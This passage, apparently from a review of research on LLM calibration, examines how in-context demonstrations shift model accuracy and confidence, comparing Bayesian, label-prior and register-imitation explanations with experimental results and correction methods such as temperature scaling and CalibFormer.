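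These errors are large enough to create a false shift. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 70% and a new context adds a hedge to every answer. As judge, GPT-4o marked 92.7% of correct plain answers and 17.9% of wrong ones as correct, so measured accuracy without hedges would be about 70%. For hedged answers, the figures were 73.7% and 11.4%, which gives about 55%. If stated confidence stayed the same, the overconfidence gap would seem to grow by 15 points, although the model was right just as often. With GPT-4-turbo as judge, accuracy would seem to rise by about 2 points.

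The judges date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may do better. Larger models were generally less sensitive in these tests, but GPT-4o's result shows that a strong model can still be affected. Researchers can avoid the problem by extracting the bare answer before judging it, or by testing the judge on plain and hedged versions of the same answers.

### A checklist for reading a study

- Look for accuracy and mean confidence under both contexts, not only the gap or ECE.
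- Check that both contexts used the same questions, and how many replies each one lost to refusals or unreadable formats.
- Find out whether the study scored the chosen answer or every option.
- For ECE, look for the number and type of bins and the sample size. Be wary of small differences based on a few hundred answers.
- Compare the shift with the variation between repeated runs, and check whether the statistics use pairs.
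- See how close confidence was to 100% at the start before accepting that a context didn't raise it.
- Look at each model's result separately before relying on an average.
- If the context changes hedging, find out who or what judged the answers and whether the judge saw the hedges.

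## Theory: why context should move confidence at all

There are three main explanations for why a model's confidence shifts with its context. The model may treat demonstrations as evidence about which task it faces, the demonstrations may bias it towards some labels regardless of the question, or it may continue in the tone of the preceding text. All three can be partly true, but they have different implications for when a shift in confidence is justified.

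### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) assumes that each training document has a hidden "concept", such as the format of a short biography, which determines which words tend to follow others. To predict the next word well, a model must infer the concept from the words so far. In this theory, the same ability lets the model use demonstrations. If a prompt pairs Albert Einstein with "German" and Mahatma Gandhi with "Indian", then "Polish" is the likely continuation after "Marie Curie was", because every line fits the pattern of a name followed by a nationality.

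If we call the hidden concept a task, the probability of an answer is an average over possible tasks:

P(answer | prompt) = sum over tasks of P(answer | task, prompt) × P(task | prompt)

Demonstrations change the last factor, the probability of each task given the prompt.

A small example shows how quickly this can raise confidence. A prompt asks for one of five labels for a news story. Under hypothesis A, the labels describe the story's topic, but with some errors: the matching label appears 80% of the time and each of the others 5%. Under hypothesis B, the labels are random, so each appears 20% of the time. A demonstration with a matching label is therefore 0.80 / 0.20 = 4 times as likely under A as under B. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by this likelihood ratio for every such demonstration:

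odds of A after k demonstrations = prior odds × 4ᵏ

The table starts with a 10% probability for A, which is odds of 1 to 9. The last column is 0.8 × P(A) + 0.2 × P(B).

| Matching demonstrations | Odds of A | Probability of A | Probability of the matching label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 10.0% | 26.0% |
| 1 | 0.44 | 30.8% | 38.5% |
| 2 | 1.78 | 64.0% | 58.4% |
| 3 | 7.11 | 87.7% | 72.6% |
| 4 | 28.4 | 96.6% | 78.0% |
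| 5 | 114 | 99.1% | 79.5% |

Four demonstrations are enough to make the model almost certain of the task. But its confidence in the answer can't exceed 80%, because knowing the task doesn't remove the labelling errors. If the prior and the likelihoods are right, accuracy rises along with confidence and the model stays calibrated on average.

Xie and colleagues proved that, with enough demonstrations, the model's most probable answer becomes the best possible one. The proof assumes that documents come from hidden Markov models, simple text generators that move between unobserved states and emit a token at each one. It also assumes that the model has learned the training distribution perfectly and that the right task is among the concepts in that distribution. Each demonstration must carry more information about the task than is lost at the unnatural joins between demonstrations (biographies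 rarely jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi"). *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) stresses that the result is not a theorem about arbitrary prompts in natural language. The proof concerns only which answer is most probable, so it doesn't guarantee that the answer's probability is calibrated.

### Why copies should add nothing

Multiplying by 4 each time is valid only if the demonstrations are independent once the task is known. In general, the likelihood ratio for two demonstrations d₁ and d₂ is

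[P(d₁ | A) / P(d₁ | B)] × [P(d₂ | d₁, A) / P(d₂ | d₁, B)]

If the two demonstrations are independent, the second factor is 4, like the first. But if the prompt's writer pasted the first demonstration again, the copy was certain to appear under either hypothesis, so it adds no evidence and the second factor is 1. Four copies of one demonstration should therefore leave the probability of A at 30.8% and that of the matching label at 38.5%. A model that treats the copies as independent reaches 96.6% and 78.0%.

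Several reports from one source are often only partly independent. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates exact values for reports that are each right 65% of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source provide as much evidence as 3 independent reports if their errors are independent, 1.70 if the correlation between them is 0.3, 1.27 if it is 0.6, and 1 if the reports always agree.

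Strong models can apply this rule. At a correlation of 0.3, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave three agreeing reports a combined weight of 1.700 and 1.702 respectively, almost exactly right. Claude Haiku 5.5 with its reasoning switched off counted three fully dependent reports as about 2.9 independent reports. That raises a starting confidence of 50% to about 86%, when it should be 65%. However, the prompts in this experiment stated the reliability and the correlation, which ordinary few-shot prompts don't, so the models could calculate the answer.

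### Objections to the Bayesian account

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the martingale property, a condition that any Bayesian learner must meet when the order of the data doesn't matter. If a model has seen 50 coin tosses and gives heads a 60% chance on the next one, it must still give heads 60%, on average, after generating 25 more tosses itself, because those tosses contain no new information about the coin.

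With 50 observed tosses, most models passed the test when they generated 25 more, but GPT-4 often failed. Failures were more common when the models generated 100. On normally distributed numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly deviated, even on short runs. GPT-3.5 was also overconfident about the coin's bias when it had seen few tosses. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

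The failures on long runs are weaker evidence than those on short ones because, as the researchers point out, small errors accumulate. A 1% chance of error at each step becomes a 63% chance of at least one error over 100 steps. All the data were synthetic and the models date from 2023 or earlier, so the result is stronger evidence against exact Bayesian inference in those models than against a useful approximation in current ones.

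Defenders have since loosened the account. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, let evidence accumulate more slowly than the number of demonstrations N:

log-odds = b + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the model's starting belief, γ the strength of the evidence and α the discount. With α = 0, every demonstration counts fully, as in the table above. With α = 0.5, sixteen demonstrations count as much as four would without the discount. In tests where demonstrations gradually pushed Llama-3.1-8B into a persona, predictions from a version of this formula correlated at 0.98 with the model's measured probabilities on held-out data. But the researchers fitted α to the model's behaviour, and a strict Bayesian would not discount independent examples. The good fit is therefore stronger evidence that the model updates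 a belief gradually than that it follows Bayes' rule. The formula also describes averages over many prompts better than individual responses. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) likewise defends only a claim about averages.

Models can also depart from Bayes' rule by giving too little weight to their own starting belief. The rule adds the log-odds of the new evidence to the full prior log-odds, so the prior has a weight of 1. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, gave models an answer from an outside source, such as a calculator, and estimated the weight the models gave their prior beliefs. On arithmetic, the weight was between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine models measured. At a weight of 0.4, a model that began with odds of 9 to 1 against a wrong answer acts as if they were only 2.4 to 1, so a faulty tool can too easily move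 it to that answer.

The form of the evidence matters too, although under Bayes' rule it should not. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave nine open-weight models the same 64 coin tosses, either as a list of outcomes or as a count of heads and tails. They then added new tosses and used the shift in each model's predictions to estimate how many tosses the model treated the original evidence as equal to. The correct number is 64. Depending on the model, the estimate was 20 to 53 for the list and 9 to 151 for the count. Larger models were no closer to 64. When models first reasoned and wrote out the counts, the estimates were 58 to 67 for both forms. Two models can therefore make the same prediction but need very different amounts of new evidence to change it.

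Bayesian behaviour also does not appear automatically in tasks expressed in words. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma-2 9B on recommending flights to a user whose preferences it had to infer from earlier choices. Without extra training, it matched the recommendation of an ideal Bayesian assistant about a third of the time, no better than picking one of the three flights at random. After training on that assistant's recommendations, it matched them 84% of the time.

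### A shift in the label prior

Demonstrations can also make some labels more likely whatever the question. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, found three such biases in GPT-3:

- **Majority-label bias** favours answers that are frequent in the prompt. With four demonstrations of fact questions, 50.2% of the model's answers repeated one of the four demonstrated answers, although the correct answer was among them only 24.7% of the time.
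- **Recency bias** favours answers near the end. After three positive film reviews and one negative one, in that order, the 2.7-billion-parameter version labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative.
- **Common-token bias** favours words that are frequent in training text. When sorting texts into 14 equally common categories, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

These biases can have large effects. Reordering the same four reviews changed accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. To measure the bias, Zhao and colleagues replaced the review with "N/A". After one negative and one positive demonstration, GPT-3 gave this empty review a 61.8% chance of being positive, rather than the 50% it should have given. They call removing this bias "calibration", but note that it differs from statistical calibration.

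*Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023) gives a precise version of the idea. For a text x, Bayes' rule splits the model's log-odds into two parts:

log [P(positive | x) / P(negative | x)] = log [P(positive) / P(negative)] + log [P(x | positive) / P(x | negative)]

The first part is the label prior, or how often the model favours each label before it reads the text. The second describes what texts with each label look like. If demonstrations distort only the first part, they add the same constant to the log-odds of every review. The model still ranks reviews correctly from most to least positive, but its cut-off is in the wrong place.

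Results from GPT2-XL with four demonstrations fit this picture. Its AUROC for separating positive from negative reviews typically exceeded 0.95, whatever the balance and order of the demonstrations. But its F1 score, which measures the quality of the final labels, hardly reached 0.8 on average. The paper acknowledges that a high AUROC is necessary but not sufficient for the second part to be sound, because a model can rank reviews correctly and still give them the wrong probabilities.

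If only the label prior is wrong, dividing it out repairs the probabilities:

corrected P(label | x) ∝ P(label | x) × q(label) / p(label)

Here p is the label prior under this prompt and q is the true share of each label. To estimate p, the method has the model generate 100 reviews, labels each one and averages the probabilities. In the paper's example prompt, p was 0.96 for positive and 0.04 for negative. The method sets q by assuming that both labels are equally common.

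With those values, a review classified as positive with 90% confidence gets 0.90 / 0.96 = 0.94 for positive and 0.10 / 0.04 = 2.5 for negative. After rescaling to sum to 1, positive has a probability of 27%, so the answer flips. A review rated 98% positive becomes 67% positive, and one rated 60% negative becomes 97% negative. The correction depends on q. If 80% of the real reviews are positive, the first review comes out 60% positive and the answer doesn't flip.

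A label-prior shift therefore makes a model overconfident when it chooses the favoured label and underconfident when it chooses another, and the two errors can cancel out in the average gap. The shift can also partly explain why Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrate to Discriminate*, found that Llama chat models were about equally accurate at high and low answer-probability confidence, with no demonstrations or with ten. In the example above, a "positive" at 90% is usually wrong and a "negative" at 60% is almost always right, so pooling the two labels hides whatever information the confidence contains. If confidence still failed to separate right from wrong answers within each label, there would have to be a cause other than the label prior.

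The label-prior account partly follows from the Bayesian one. If three of four example reviews are positive, that is some evidence that positive reviews are common, and a few examples may not outweigh the label biases a model learned in training. Recency bias is harder to justify, because the order of randomly chosen examples carries no information. However, Xie and colleagues found order effects even in small models trained on synthetic text generated from their theory. Order effects are therefore stronger evidence against exact Bayesian inference over independent examples than against the broader idea that models infer a task.

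### Imitation of register

The imitation account, unlike task inference or a label shift, explains why a confident tone in a prompt should lead to confident wording in the reply. A model continues the kind of text it has received, including its style, so confident text produces confident wording whatever the model's chance of being right.

The reason lies in pretraining, which minimises the next-token loss:

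loss = − sum over t of log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to each token the author wrote, whether or not the author was right.

In a hypothetical type of document, writers put "definitely" before 80% of their claims, although only 70% of the claims are true. If a model gives "definitely" a probability of p in these positions, its expected loss is −0.8 log p − 0.2 log(1 − p), which doesn't depend on the share of true claims. The loss is lowest, at 0.500, when p = 0.8. Reducing p to 0.7 to match the writers' accuracy would raise the loss to 0.526.

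Truth still affects a model's predictions indirectly. Most texts that name the capital of France name Paris, so a model that has learned this fact predicts them better. Similarly, imitated certainty would carry some information if authors mostly wrote "definitely" before true claims, which is an empirical question about the training text. The argument applies most directly to base models, because later training to follow instructions can reward other things, including honest wording.

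*Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) found that repeating a phrase in a prompt, as in "Apple is red", "Orange is red", "Banana is red", made the phrase more probable. This happened even when random tokens replaced the words around it, and the effect was larger for longer phrases. The model can therefore copy a form without inferring any sensible task. This gives some indirect support to the idea that a model can copy a confident register from its prompt, but the experiment tested exact phrases, and many different words can express confidence.

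A broader Bayesian account could also explain imitation. If the hidden concept includes the author's style, a boastful context is good evidence that the author will keep boasting, but no evidence that the author is right. With enough hidden concepts, though, the account fits almost any result, so to test it, researchers must specify the possible concepts and their likelihoods before they see the data.

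### Where the accounts disagree

The table compares the accounts in their narrow forms, in which the Bayesian model infers only the task.

| Test | Bayesian inference over tasks | Label-prior shift | Imitation of register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat one demonstration | No change after the first copy | The repeated label gains and the others lose | The repeated phrasing and tone become more likely |
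| Add irrelevant text | No change | No change unless the text favours a label | Wording follows the tone of the added text |
| Compare answer probability with wording | Both move together | Label probabilities can move alone | Wording can move alone |

In *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that LLaMA-7B had a higher expected calibration error (ECE) with repeated demonstrations than with varied ones. This could reflect double counting or a label shift, since repeating an example also repeats its label. A better test would repeat one positive and one negative example equally often and vary which comes last. If the model then became more confident in its predictions of both labels, a label shift couldn't explain the increase.

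Irrelevant text is equally likely under every task, so it should leave a Bayesian model's confidence unchanged. In *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), irrelevant evidence lowered stated confidence and token probabilities, though not confidence measured by sampling repeated answers. These drops contradict the narrow Bayesian account, but they don't clearly support the imitation account, which predicts a drop only if the added text sounds doubtful.

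The best evidence that a model's probabilities can disagree with its statements comes from Li and colleagues' coin-toss experiments. They scored how closely each output followed the share of heads in the prompt, where 1 means following it fully and 0 means ignoring it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the next-token probability of heads scored 0.74 after a list of 64 tosses, but only 0.01 after a sentence that gave the coin's probability of heads. The three smallest models' stated estimates showed the reverse pattern, scoring at most 0.32 after the list and at least 0.5 after the sentence. The two outputs would agree if they came from a single Bayesian belief. The gap was smaller in some larger models, with Qwen3.8-27B's stated estimate scoring 0.97 after the list. The experiments measured only estimates of a coin's bias, so they don't show whether hedges and boosters disagree with answer probabilities in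 the same way.

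## Experiments with demonstrations in the prompt

Demonstrations usually make a model both more accurate and more confident. Their effect on calibration depends on which of the two rises more, and this varies with the task, the model and the examples. The same demonstrations can leave a model underconfident on one kind of question and overconfident on another.

### From zero to eight demonstrations

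In an early and detailed test, Zhang and colleagues gave Meta's LLaMA base models between zero and eight demonstrations. They drew the demonstrations from each task's training set, ran every experiment ten times, and calculated ECE from the answer probabilities, using ten bins. The table shows their results for the largest model, LLaMA-30B, on two tasks. SST-2 asks whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. Commonsense QA is a multiple-choice test with five options, and its demonstrations included an explanation of each answer.

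| Demonstrations | SST-2 accuracy | SST-2 ECE | Commonsense QA accuracy | Commonsense QA ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.607 | 0.083 | 0.356 | 0.048 |
| 1 | 0.930 | 0.163 | 0.589 | 0.232 |
| 2 | 0.940 | 0.139 | 0.608 | 0.290 |
| 3 | 0.961 | 0.126 | 0.675 | 0.253 |
| 4 | 0.964 | 0.112 | 0.644 | 0.283 |
| 8 | 0.964 | 0.080 | 0.653 | 0.289 |

On both tasks, the first demonstration greatly improved accuracy but made calibration worse. Zhang and colleagues say that calibration generally worsens with a few demonstrations and recovers with more, whereas in earlier work ECE fell steadily. The SST-2 results fit this pattern, but ECE on Commonsense QA was as high with eight demonstrations as with two.

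On SST-2, the model was mostly underconfident. Overconfidence can contribute at most 1 minus accuracy to ECE, and with one demonstration that limit was 0.07. ECE was 0.163, so at least 0.093 of it came from bins where confidence was too low, and mean confidence was at least 2.3 points below accuracy. The same argument applies to every later row. With eight demonstrations, underconfidence accounted for at least 0.044 of the 0.080. Someone who accepted only answers above 90% confidence would have sent many correct labels back for checking.

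With four demonstrations, LLaMA-30B was overconfident on Commonsense QA. Nearly all of its answers had a confidence above 0.8, but only 64% were right. The bound alone doesn't show this, because accuracy was low enough to allow either overconfidence or underconfidence. Together, the results on the two tasks look like the hard-easy effect.

The exact SST-2 figures are uncertain because an appendix to the same paper lists different ECEs alongside the same accuracies, 0.339 with one demonstration and 0.287 with eight. Those values would mean even more underconfidence and would remove most of the recovery.

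### What the first demonstration teaches

For a few tasks, Zhang and colleagues also published mean confidence, so we can see what changed. In the AG News task, the model sorts news stories into four topics.

| Demonstrations | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.370 | 0.214 | −0.156 | 0.261 |
| 1 | 0.830 | 0.821 | −0.009 | 0.043 |
| 4 | 0.821 | 0.819 | −0.002 | 0.049 |
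| 8 | 0.855 | 0.865 | +0.010 | 0.047 |

Here one demonstration raised confidence by 61 points and accuracy by 46 points. Because the model was underconfident at first, the larger rise in confidence greatly improved calibration.

If a model divides all its probability among four labels, the largest share is at least 0.25. The starting value was only 0.214, so LLaMA-30B must have given some of its probability to words that weren't labels. Its entropy, a measure of how widely probability is spread, was 3.92, which is also above the maximum for four labels (1.39 nats, or 2 bits). A large part of the jump in confidence therefore probably came from learning what an answer looks like, and had little to do with how hard any particular story was to classify.

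One demonstration isn't always enough. On CB, a task about whether a passage implies a statement, LLaMA-30B had a mean confidence of 0.629 and an accuracy of 0.814 with four demonstrations. With eight, confidence was 0.577 and accuracy 0.796, so the model was still underconfident by about 22 points. (The main results give an ECE of 0.181 for this last case, which can't be right if the other two figures are, because ECE is never smaller than the absolute gap. The appendix gives 0.359.)

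The choice of example can matter more than the number of examples. On CB, the standard deviation of accuracy across the ten runs was 30 points with one demonstration and about 7 points with three or four. A study that tests a single one-shot prompt may therefore mostly measure the effect of the particular example it used.

If the first demonstration mainly teaches the answer format, it should have less effect on a model already trained to follow instructions. Zhang and colleagues' results for Llama-2-7B and its chat version are broadly consistent with this. The table gives ECE.

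| Task | Model | 0 demonstrations | 1 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Base | 0.018 | 0.180 | 0.040 |
| SST-2 | Chat | 0.039 | 0.033 | 0.037 |
| AG News | Base | 0.102 | 0.037 | 0.053 |
| AG News | Chat | 0.164 | 0.162 | 0.127 |
| RTE | Base | 0.044 | 0.076 | 0.083 |
| RTE | Chat | 0.165 | 0.218 | 0.172 |

One demonstration barely changed the chat model's ECE on SST-2 and AG News, but on RTE, which asks whether one text follows from another, it raised ECE and lowered accuracy from 0.729 to 0.685. One demonstration also raised the ECE of Alpaca-7B, a LLaMA model fine-tuned on instructions, from 0.043 to 0.123 on AG News. Zhang and colleagues conclude that tuning makes models more accurate but worse calibrated, especially on reasoning tasks. That is true on average in their tests, but on SST-2 with one demonstration, the chat model was much the better calibrated of the two.

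### Demonstrated reasoning

A demonstration can include an explanation between the question and the answer, which leads the model to write its own explanation before it answers. Zhang and colleagues used such demonstrations for all four reasoning tasks. With four demonstrations in the prompt, the three LLaMA models were consistently overconfident, mostly with an ECE above 0.15.

One example asks what you would do if you were curious but blind and paralysed. The right option is "analyse". LLaMA-7B chose "go somewhere" with a probability of 0.50, and LLaMA-13B chose "hear news" with a probability of 0.87. LLaMA-30B wrote that a blind person can't hear news, concluded that you could go somewhere to see things, and chose "go somewhere" with a probability of 0.97. In a sample of 100 answers, larger models and prompts with more demonstrations tended to produce more wrong answers with high confidence.

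Zhang and colleagues attribute the worse calibration to the explanations. This is plausible, because written reasoning can inflate answer probabilities, but they didn't compare the same questions with and without explanations in the demonstrations. Going from zero to one demonstration adds an example, its label and an explanation together, and the reasoning tasks were harder than the classification tasks. Some of the overconfidence could come from the difficulty of the tasks or the length of the model's own reasoning.

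### Repeated examples

The Bayesian account of demonstrations predicts that repeating an example adds nothing. Zhang and colleagues tested repetition on SST-2 with LLaMA-7B. They either repeated a review with its label, or repeated only the review and gave the label once at the end. Each cell shows accuracy, then ECE.

| Examples in the prompt | All different | Review and label repeated | Review repeated, one label |
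|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.740, 0.098 | 0.740, 0.098 | 0.740, 0.098 |
| 2 | 0.877, 0.132 | 0.693, 0.155 | 0.668, 0.208 |
| 4 | 0.917, 0.108 | 0.801, 0.117 | 0.657, 0.220 |
| 8 | 0.954, 0.064 | 0.820, 0.111 | 0.607, 0.219 |

Repeating the review without its label hurt performance the most, lowering accuracy from 0.740 to 0.607 and more than doubling ECE. This isn't a clean test of double counting, though, because the prompt also shows the model an odd format in which several reviews precede a single label.

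The middle column is more relevant to the theory. An ideal Bayesian model would have kept the first row's values throughout. LLaMA-7B's accuracy fell with two copies and then rose somewhat above its one-copy level, while its ECE ended slightly higher. The extra copies clearly affected the model, so it didn't treat them as redundant. But the results don't show whether its confidence became too high or too low, and the bound can't determine this at these accuracies.

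Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2025) found a result closer to the Bayesian prediction in *Uncertainty Unveiled*. Adding new examples lowered the entropy of Llama-3.1-8B's answers on AG News and a logic task, but repeating the same 4 or 10 examples didn't have the same effect. Each repeated set contained several different examples, which may explain part of the contrast with LLaMA-7B.

### Similar examples and their order

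Many applications use demonstrations that resemble the question because these often improve accuracy. Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, compared similar demonstrations with randomly chosen ones on eight classification tasks, including tool use, toxicity detection and medical questions. They used a smoothed version of ECE that avoids hard bin edges and reported it as a percentage.

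Similar examples gave better calibration on average than random ones for all four models tested. For Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, mean ECE was 25.7% with random examples and 18.3% with similar ones. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model from 2025, it was 12.2% with random examples and 10.2% with similar ones. The effect depended heavily on the task. On MetaTool, a test of choosing the right software tool, Phi-4-mini's ECE fell from 23.0% to 9.4%. On a task about product reviews that describe hypothetical situations ("I wish I would have loved this one"), similar examples made calibration worse for Phi-4-mini, Gemma 4 E4B and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

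The improvement may come from higher accuracy rather than from similar examples making the model more cautious. A question about a lost bank card will often have the same label as the examples most similar to it, so including them may raise accuracy towards a confidence that was already high.

Adding more examples had a weaker effect than choosing better ones. As Dhar and colleagues increased the number of demonstrations, Phi-4-mini's accuracy usually rose, but its average ECE improved only mildly. On individual tasks, the changes were erratic. As the prompt grew, ECE moved up and down on a toxicity test. It worsened on a test of when to call a tool, although accuracy there stayed about the same. A developer who adds examples until accuracy stops improving can't assume that calibration is also at its best.

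The order of the examples explained only a small part of the error. Averaging Phi-4-mini's predictions over five random orders lowered mean ECE from 25.7% to 21.4%. Correcting for the label bias that a prompt creates raised ECE to 27.8%. Label bias can distort confidence, but it was probably not the main cause of the miscalibration on these tasks, at least as this correction estimates it.

### Hundreds of demonstrations

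Zhang and colleagues used at most eight demonstrations, partly because the first LLaMA models had short context windows. Wang, Sheng and colleagues used up to 128 on easier tasks and 240 on logic puzzles. They tested three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.2 and Qwen1.5-7B.

They tested each question with six different sets of demonstrations and split the total entropy into two parts. One is the average entropy under a single set. The other comes from disagreement between sets. Suppose one set leads the model to give two options probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while another leads it to give 0.5 to each. The two entropies are 0.325 and 0.693, with a mean of 0.509. The averaged prediction is 0.7 and 0.3, which has an entropy of 0.611. The remaining 0.102 is the disagreement. (The paper calls the first part epistemic and the second aleatoric, whereas many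 other papers use these names the other way round.)

With more demonstrations in each set, accuracy rose and total entropy fell, mostly because the model became more certain under each individual set. On AG News, going from 4 to 128 demonstrations lowered Llama-3.1-8B's entropy on 91% of questions and raised it on 9%.

The logic puzzles, which ask for the order of three, five or seven objects, needed far more demonstrations. On the three-object version, 80 demonstrations raised entropy on 47% of questions and lowered it on 40%, and overall accuracy was lower than with 4. With 240 demonstrations, entropy was lower on 62% of questions and accuracy was about 10 points higher than with 4. Qwen1.5-7B was less predictable, and on some puzzles it did about as well with 10 demonstrations as with 240. In Qwen2.5-14B, but not in Qwen2.5-32B, disagreement between sets began to grow again after 80 demonstrations,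 which Wang and colleagues attribute to noise from the long input.

These results don't establish that calibration improved, because confidence may have risen more than accuracy. Wang and colleagues found that the AUROC for using entropy to separate right answers from wrong ones stayed high and fairly stable with more demonstrations, but AUROC doesn't measure calibration.

Their explanation for the falling entropy is also incomplete. They argue that more demonstrations widen the gap between the scores, or logits, of the best option and its rivals, and also raise the best option's score. Only the gap affects the probabilities, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. But for Llama-3.1-8B on Commonsense QA, the average gap shrank from 2.86 with 4 demonstrations to 2.53 with 128.

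### Demonstrations compared with fine-tuning

A developer with a few dozen labelled examples can put some of them in the prompt or use them to train the model. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Miscalibrated In-Context Learners*, compared these options on seven classification tasks. They tested Flan-T5-large, a small instruction-tuned model with 783 million parameters. It answered without demonstrations or fine-tuning, with three demonstrations, after fine-tuning on the task (usually on 50 examples), or after fine-tuning on prompts that contained three demonstrations. The table gives ECE for five of the tasks.

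| Task | No demonstrations | Three demonstrations | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, five grades (SST-5) | 0.142 | 0.183 | 0.403 | 0.360 |
| Inference between texts (ANLI) | 0.356 | 0.351 | 0.316 | 0.280 |
| Banking requests (NLU++) | 0.231 | 0.129 | 0.011 | 0.002 |
| Party manifestos | 0.432 | 0.476 | 0.201 | 0.214 |
| Hate speech | 0.318 | 0.271 | 0.354 | 0.193 |

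Demonstrations alone had no consistent effect on calibration. They clearly improved it on banking requests, improved it a little on hate speech, and slightly worsened it on film reviews and manifestos. Fine-tuning caused larger changes in both directions. On the three tasks that Flan-T5 hadn't seen in its original training (the last three rows), adding demonstrations to fine-tuning lowered ECE by about 0.05 on average, but almost all of this drop came from hate speech, where the results also varied a lot between runs.

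The two missing tasks are SST-2 and RTE, for which the paper reports ECE values between 0.81 and 0.95. These values are too high to be ordinary ECE for the chosen answer. Without demonstrations, Flan-T5-large got 94.7% of SST-2 right, so overconfidence could contribute at most 0.053. Confidence in the better of two options is at least 0.5, so underconfidence could add at most another 0.5. The paper also reports a log loss of 0.147 for the same predictions, which implies that the model gave the correct label an average probability of at least 86%. Either the calculation contains an error or the ECE figures measure something else, which is a reason to treat the paper's other ECE values with some caution too.

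### Combining several prompts

If confidence depends on which examples are in the prompt, one remedy is to try several prompts and combine the predictions, which Li and colleagues call self-ensembling. They varied the demonstrations, the instruction wording, or both, and compared three ways of combining the predictions.

The most effective method takes each label's highest probability across all prompts, then rescales these values to add up to 1. Suppose one prompt gives two labels probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, and another gives them 0.60 and 0.40. The highest values are 0.95 and 0.40, which rescale to 0.70 and 0.30. Averaging would give 0.775 and 0.225. Taking the maximum therefore lowers confidence more than averaging does when prompts disagree, and leaves it unchanged when they agree.

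Across the tasks and learning methods, self-ensembling reduced mean ECE by 43%. With demonstrations and no fine-tuning, varying the wording helped more than varying the examples. On the manifestos, ECE fell from 0.476 to 0.415 with varied examples, to 0.268 with varied wording, and to 0.193 with both. Varying both also made the labels slightly worse, lowering the F1 score from 13.0 to 11.2 out of 100. Majority voting hardly affected ECE.

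The maximum method works by reducing confidence, so it suits overconfident models. It would probably have worsened LLaMA-30B's calibration on SST-2, where the model's confidence was already too low.

### Correcting confidence with labelled examples

Another approach is to leave the prompt unchanged and adjust the confidence afterwards. Temperature scaling, the standard method, divides all of a model's logits by one number, T. A T greater than 1 makes every prediction less confident, and a T less than 1 makes every prediction more confident. Scaling-binning is more flexible. It fits a correction function to labelled data, sorts the results into bins with equal numbers of answers, and replaces each value with the average for its bin.

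Zhang and colleagues tried both on Llama-2-7B. The table shows ECE with one demonstration when they fitted the correction separately to each prompt.

| Task | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Scaling-binning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.223 | 0.176 | 0.004 |
| CB | 0.316 | 0.217 | 0.088 |
| RTE | 0.110 | 0.082 | 0.086 |
| AG News | 0.057 | 0.074 | 0.019 |

Temperature scaling left large errors on SST-2 and CB and slightly increased the error on AG News. One likely reason is that a single temperature can't correct a shift in the label prior. In the earlier example of such a shift, a review that the model rated 90% positive had only a 27% chance of being positive. Correcting this would mean changing the log-odds from +2.2 to −1.0, but temperature scaling divides them by a positive number, which can't change their sign. Temperature scaling also works poorly when a model is overconfident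 in some bins and underconfident in others.

Scaling-binning did much better on three of the four tasks. However, the comparison uses only ECE, which wouldn't show whether the averaging lost information about which answers to trust. The correction also depends on the prompt. When Zhang and colleagues fitted it to SST-2 prompts without demonstrations and then applied it to prompts with one, ECE was 0.062 instead of 0.004.

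Both corrections also require labelled data beyond the few examples in the prompt, which developers who rely on demonstrations often don't have. Dhar and colleagues avoid this requirement by reusing the demonstrations as a small validation set. A language model processes a prompt from left to right, so one can record its prediction for each demonstration before it processes the label. Comparing these predictions with the labels shows how reliable the model's confidence is under this prompt.

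Suppose a prompt contains ten labelled reviews, and the model gives its preferred label a probability of 95% on each but is right on only six. If it then gives 95% to its answer on a new review, that figure looks much too high. Temperature scaling fitted to these ten predictions would give T = 7.3, which turns 95% into 60%. But with six right out of only ten, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 83%, so a correction based on these predictions alone may overfit.

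Dhar and colleagues trained a separate small network, CalibFormer, to judge how much weight such a record deserves. At each position, it receives five numbers:

- the language model's highest label probability
- its second-highest label probability
- whether its previous prediction was right
- the probability it gave to the previous correct label
- the squared error of that probability

CalibFormer uses this sequence to estimate the chance that the model's answer to the final question is right, then rescales the label probabilities so that the top one matches this estimate. It has only 0.61 million parameters and doesn't use the text of the question or the language model's internal activity. Dhar and colleagues trained it once, on ten tasks and three open-weight models, and tested it on eight other tasks and four other models. They also fitted temperature scaling to the demonstrations. The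 table shows mean ECE as a percentage, and for temperature scaling it gives the better of two versions.

| Model | Examples | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | CalibFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | Random | 25.7 | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Similar | 18.3 | 8.4 | 6.1 |
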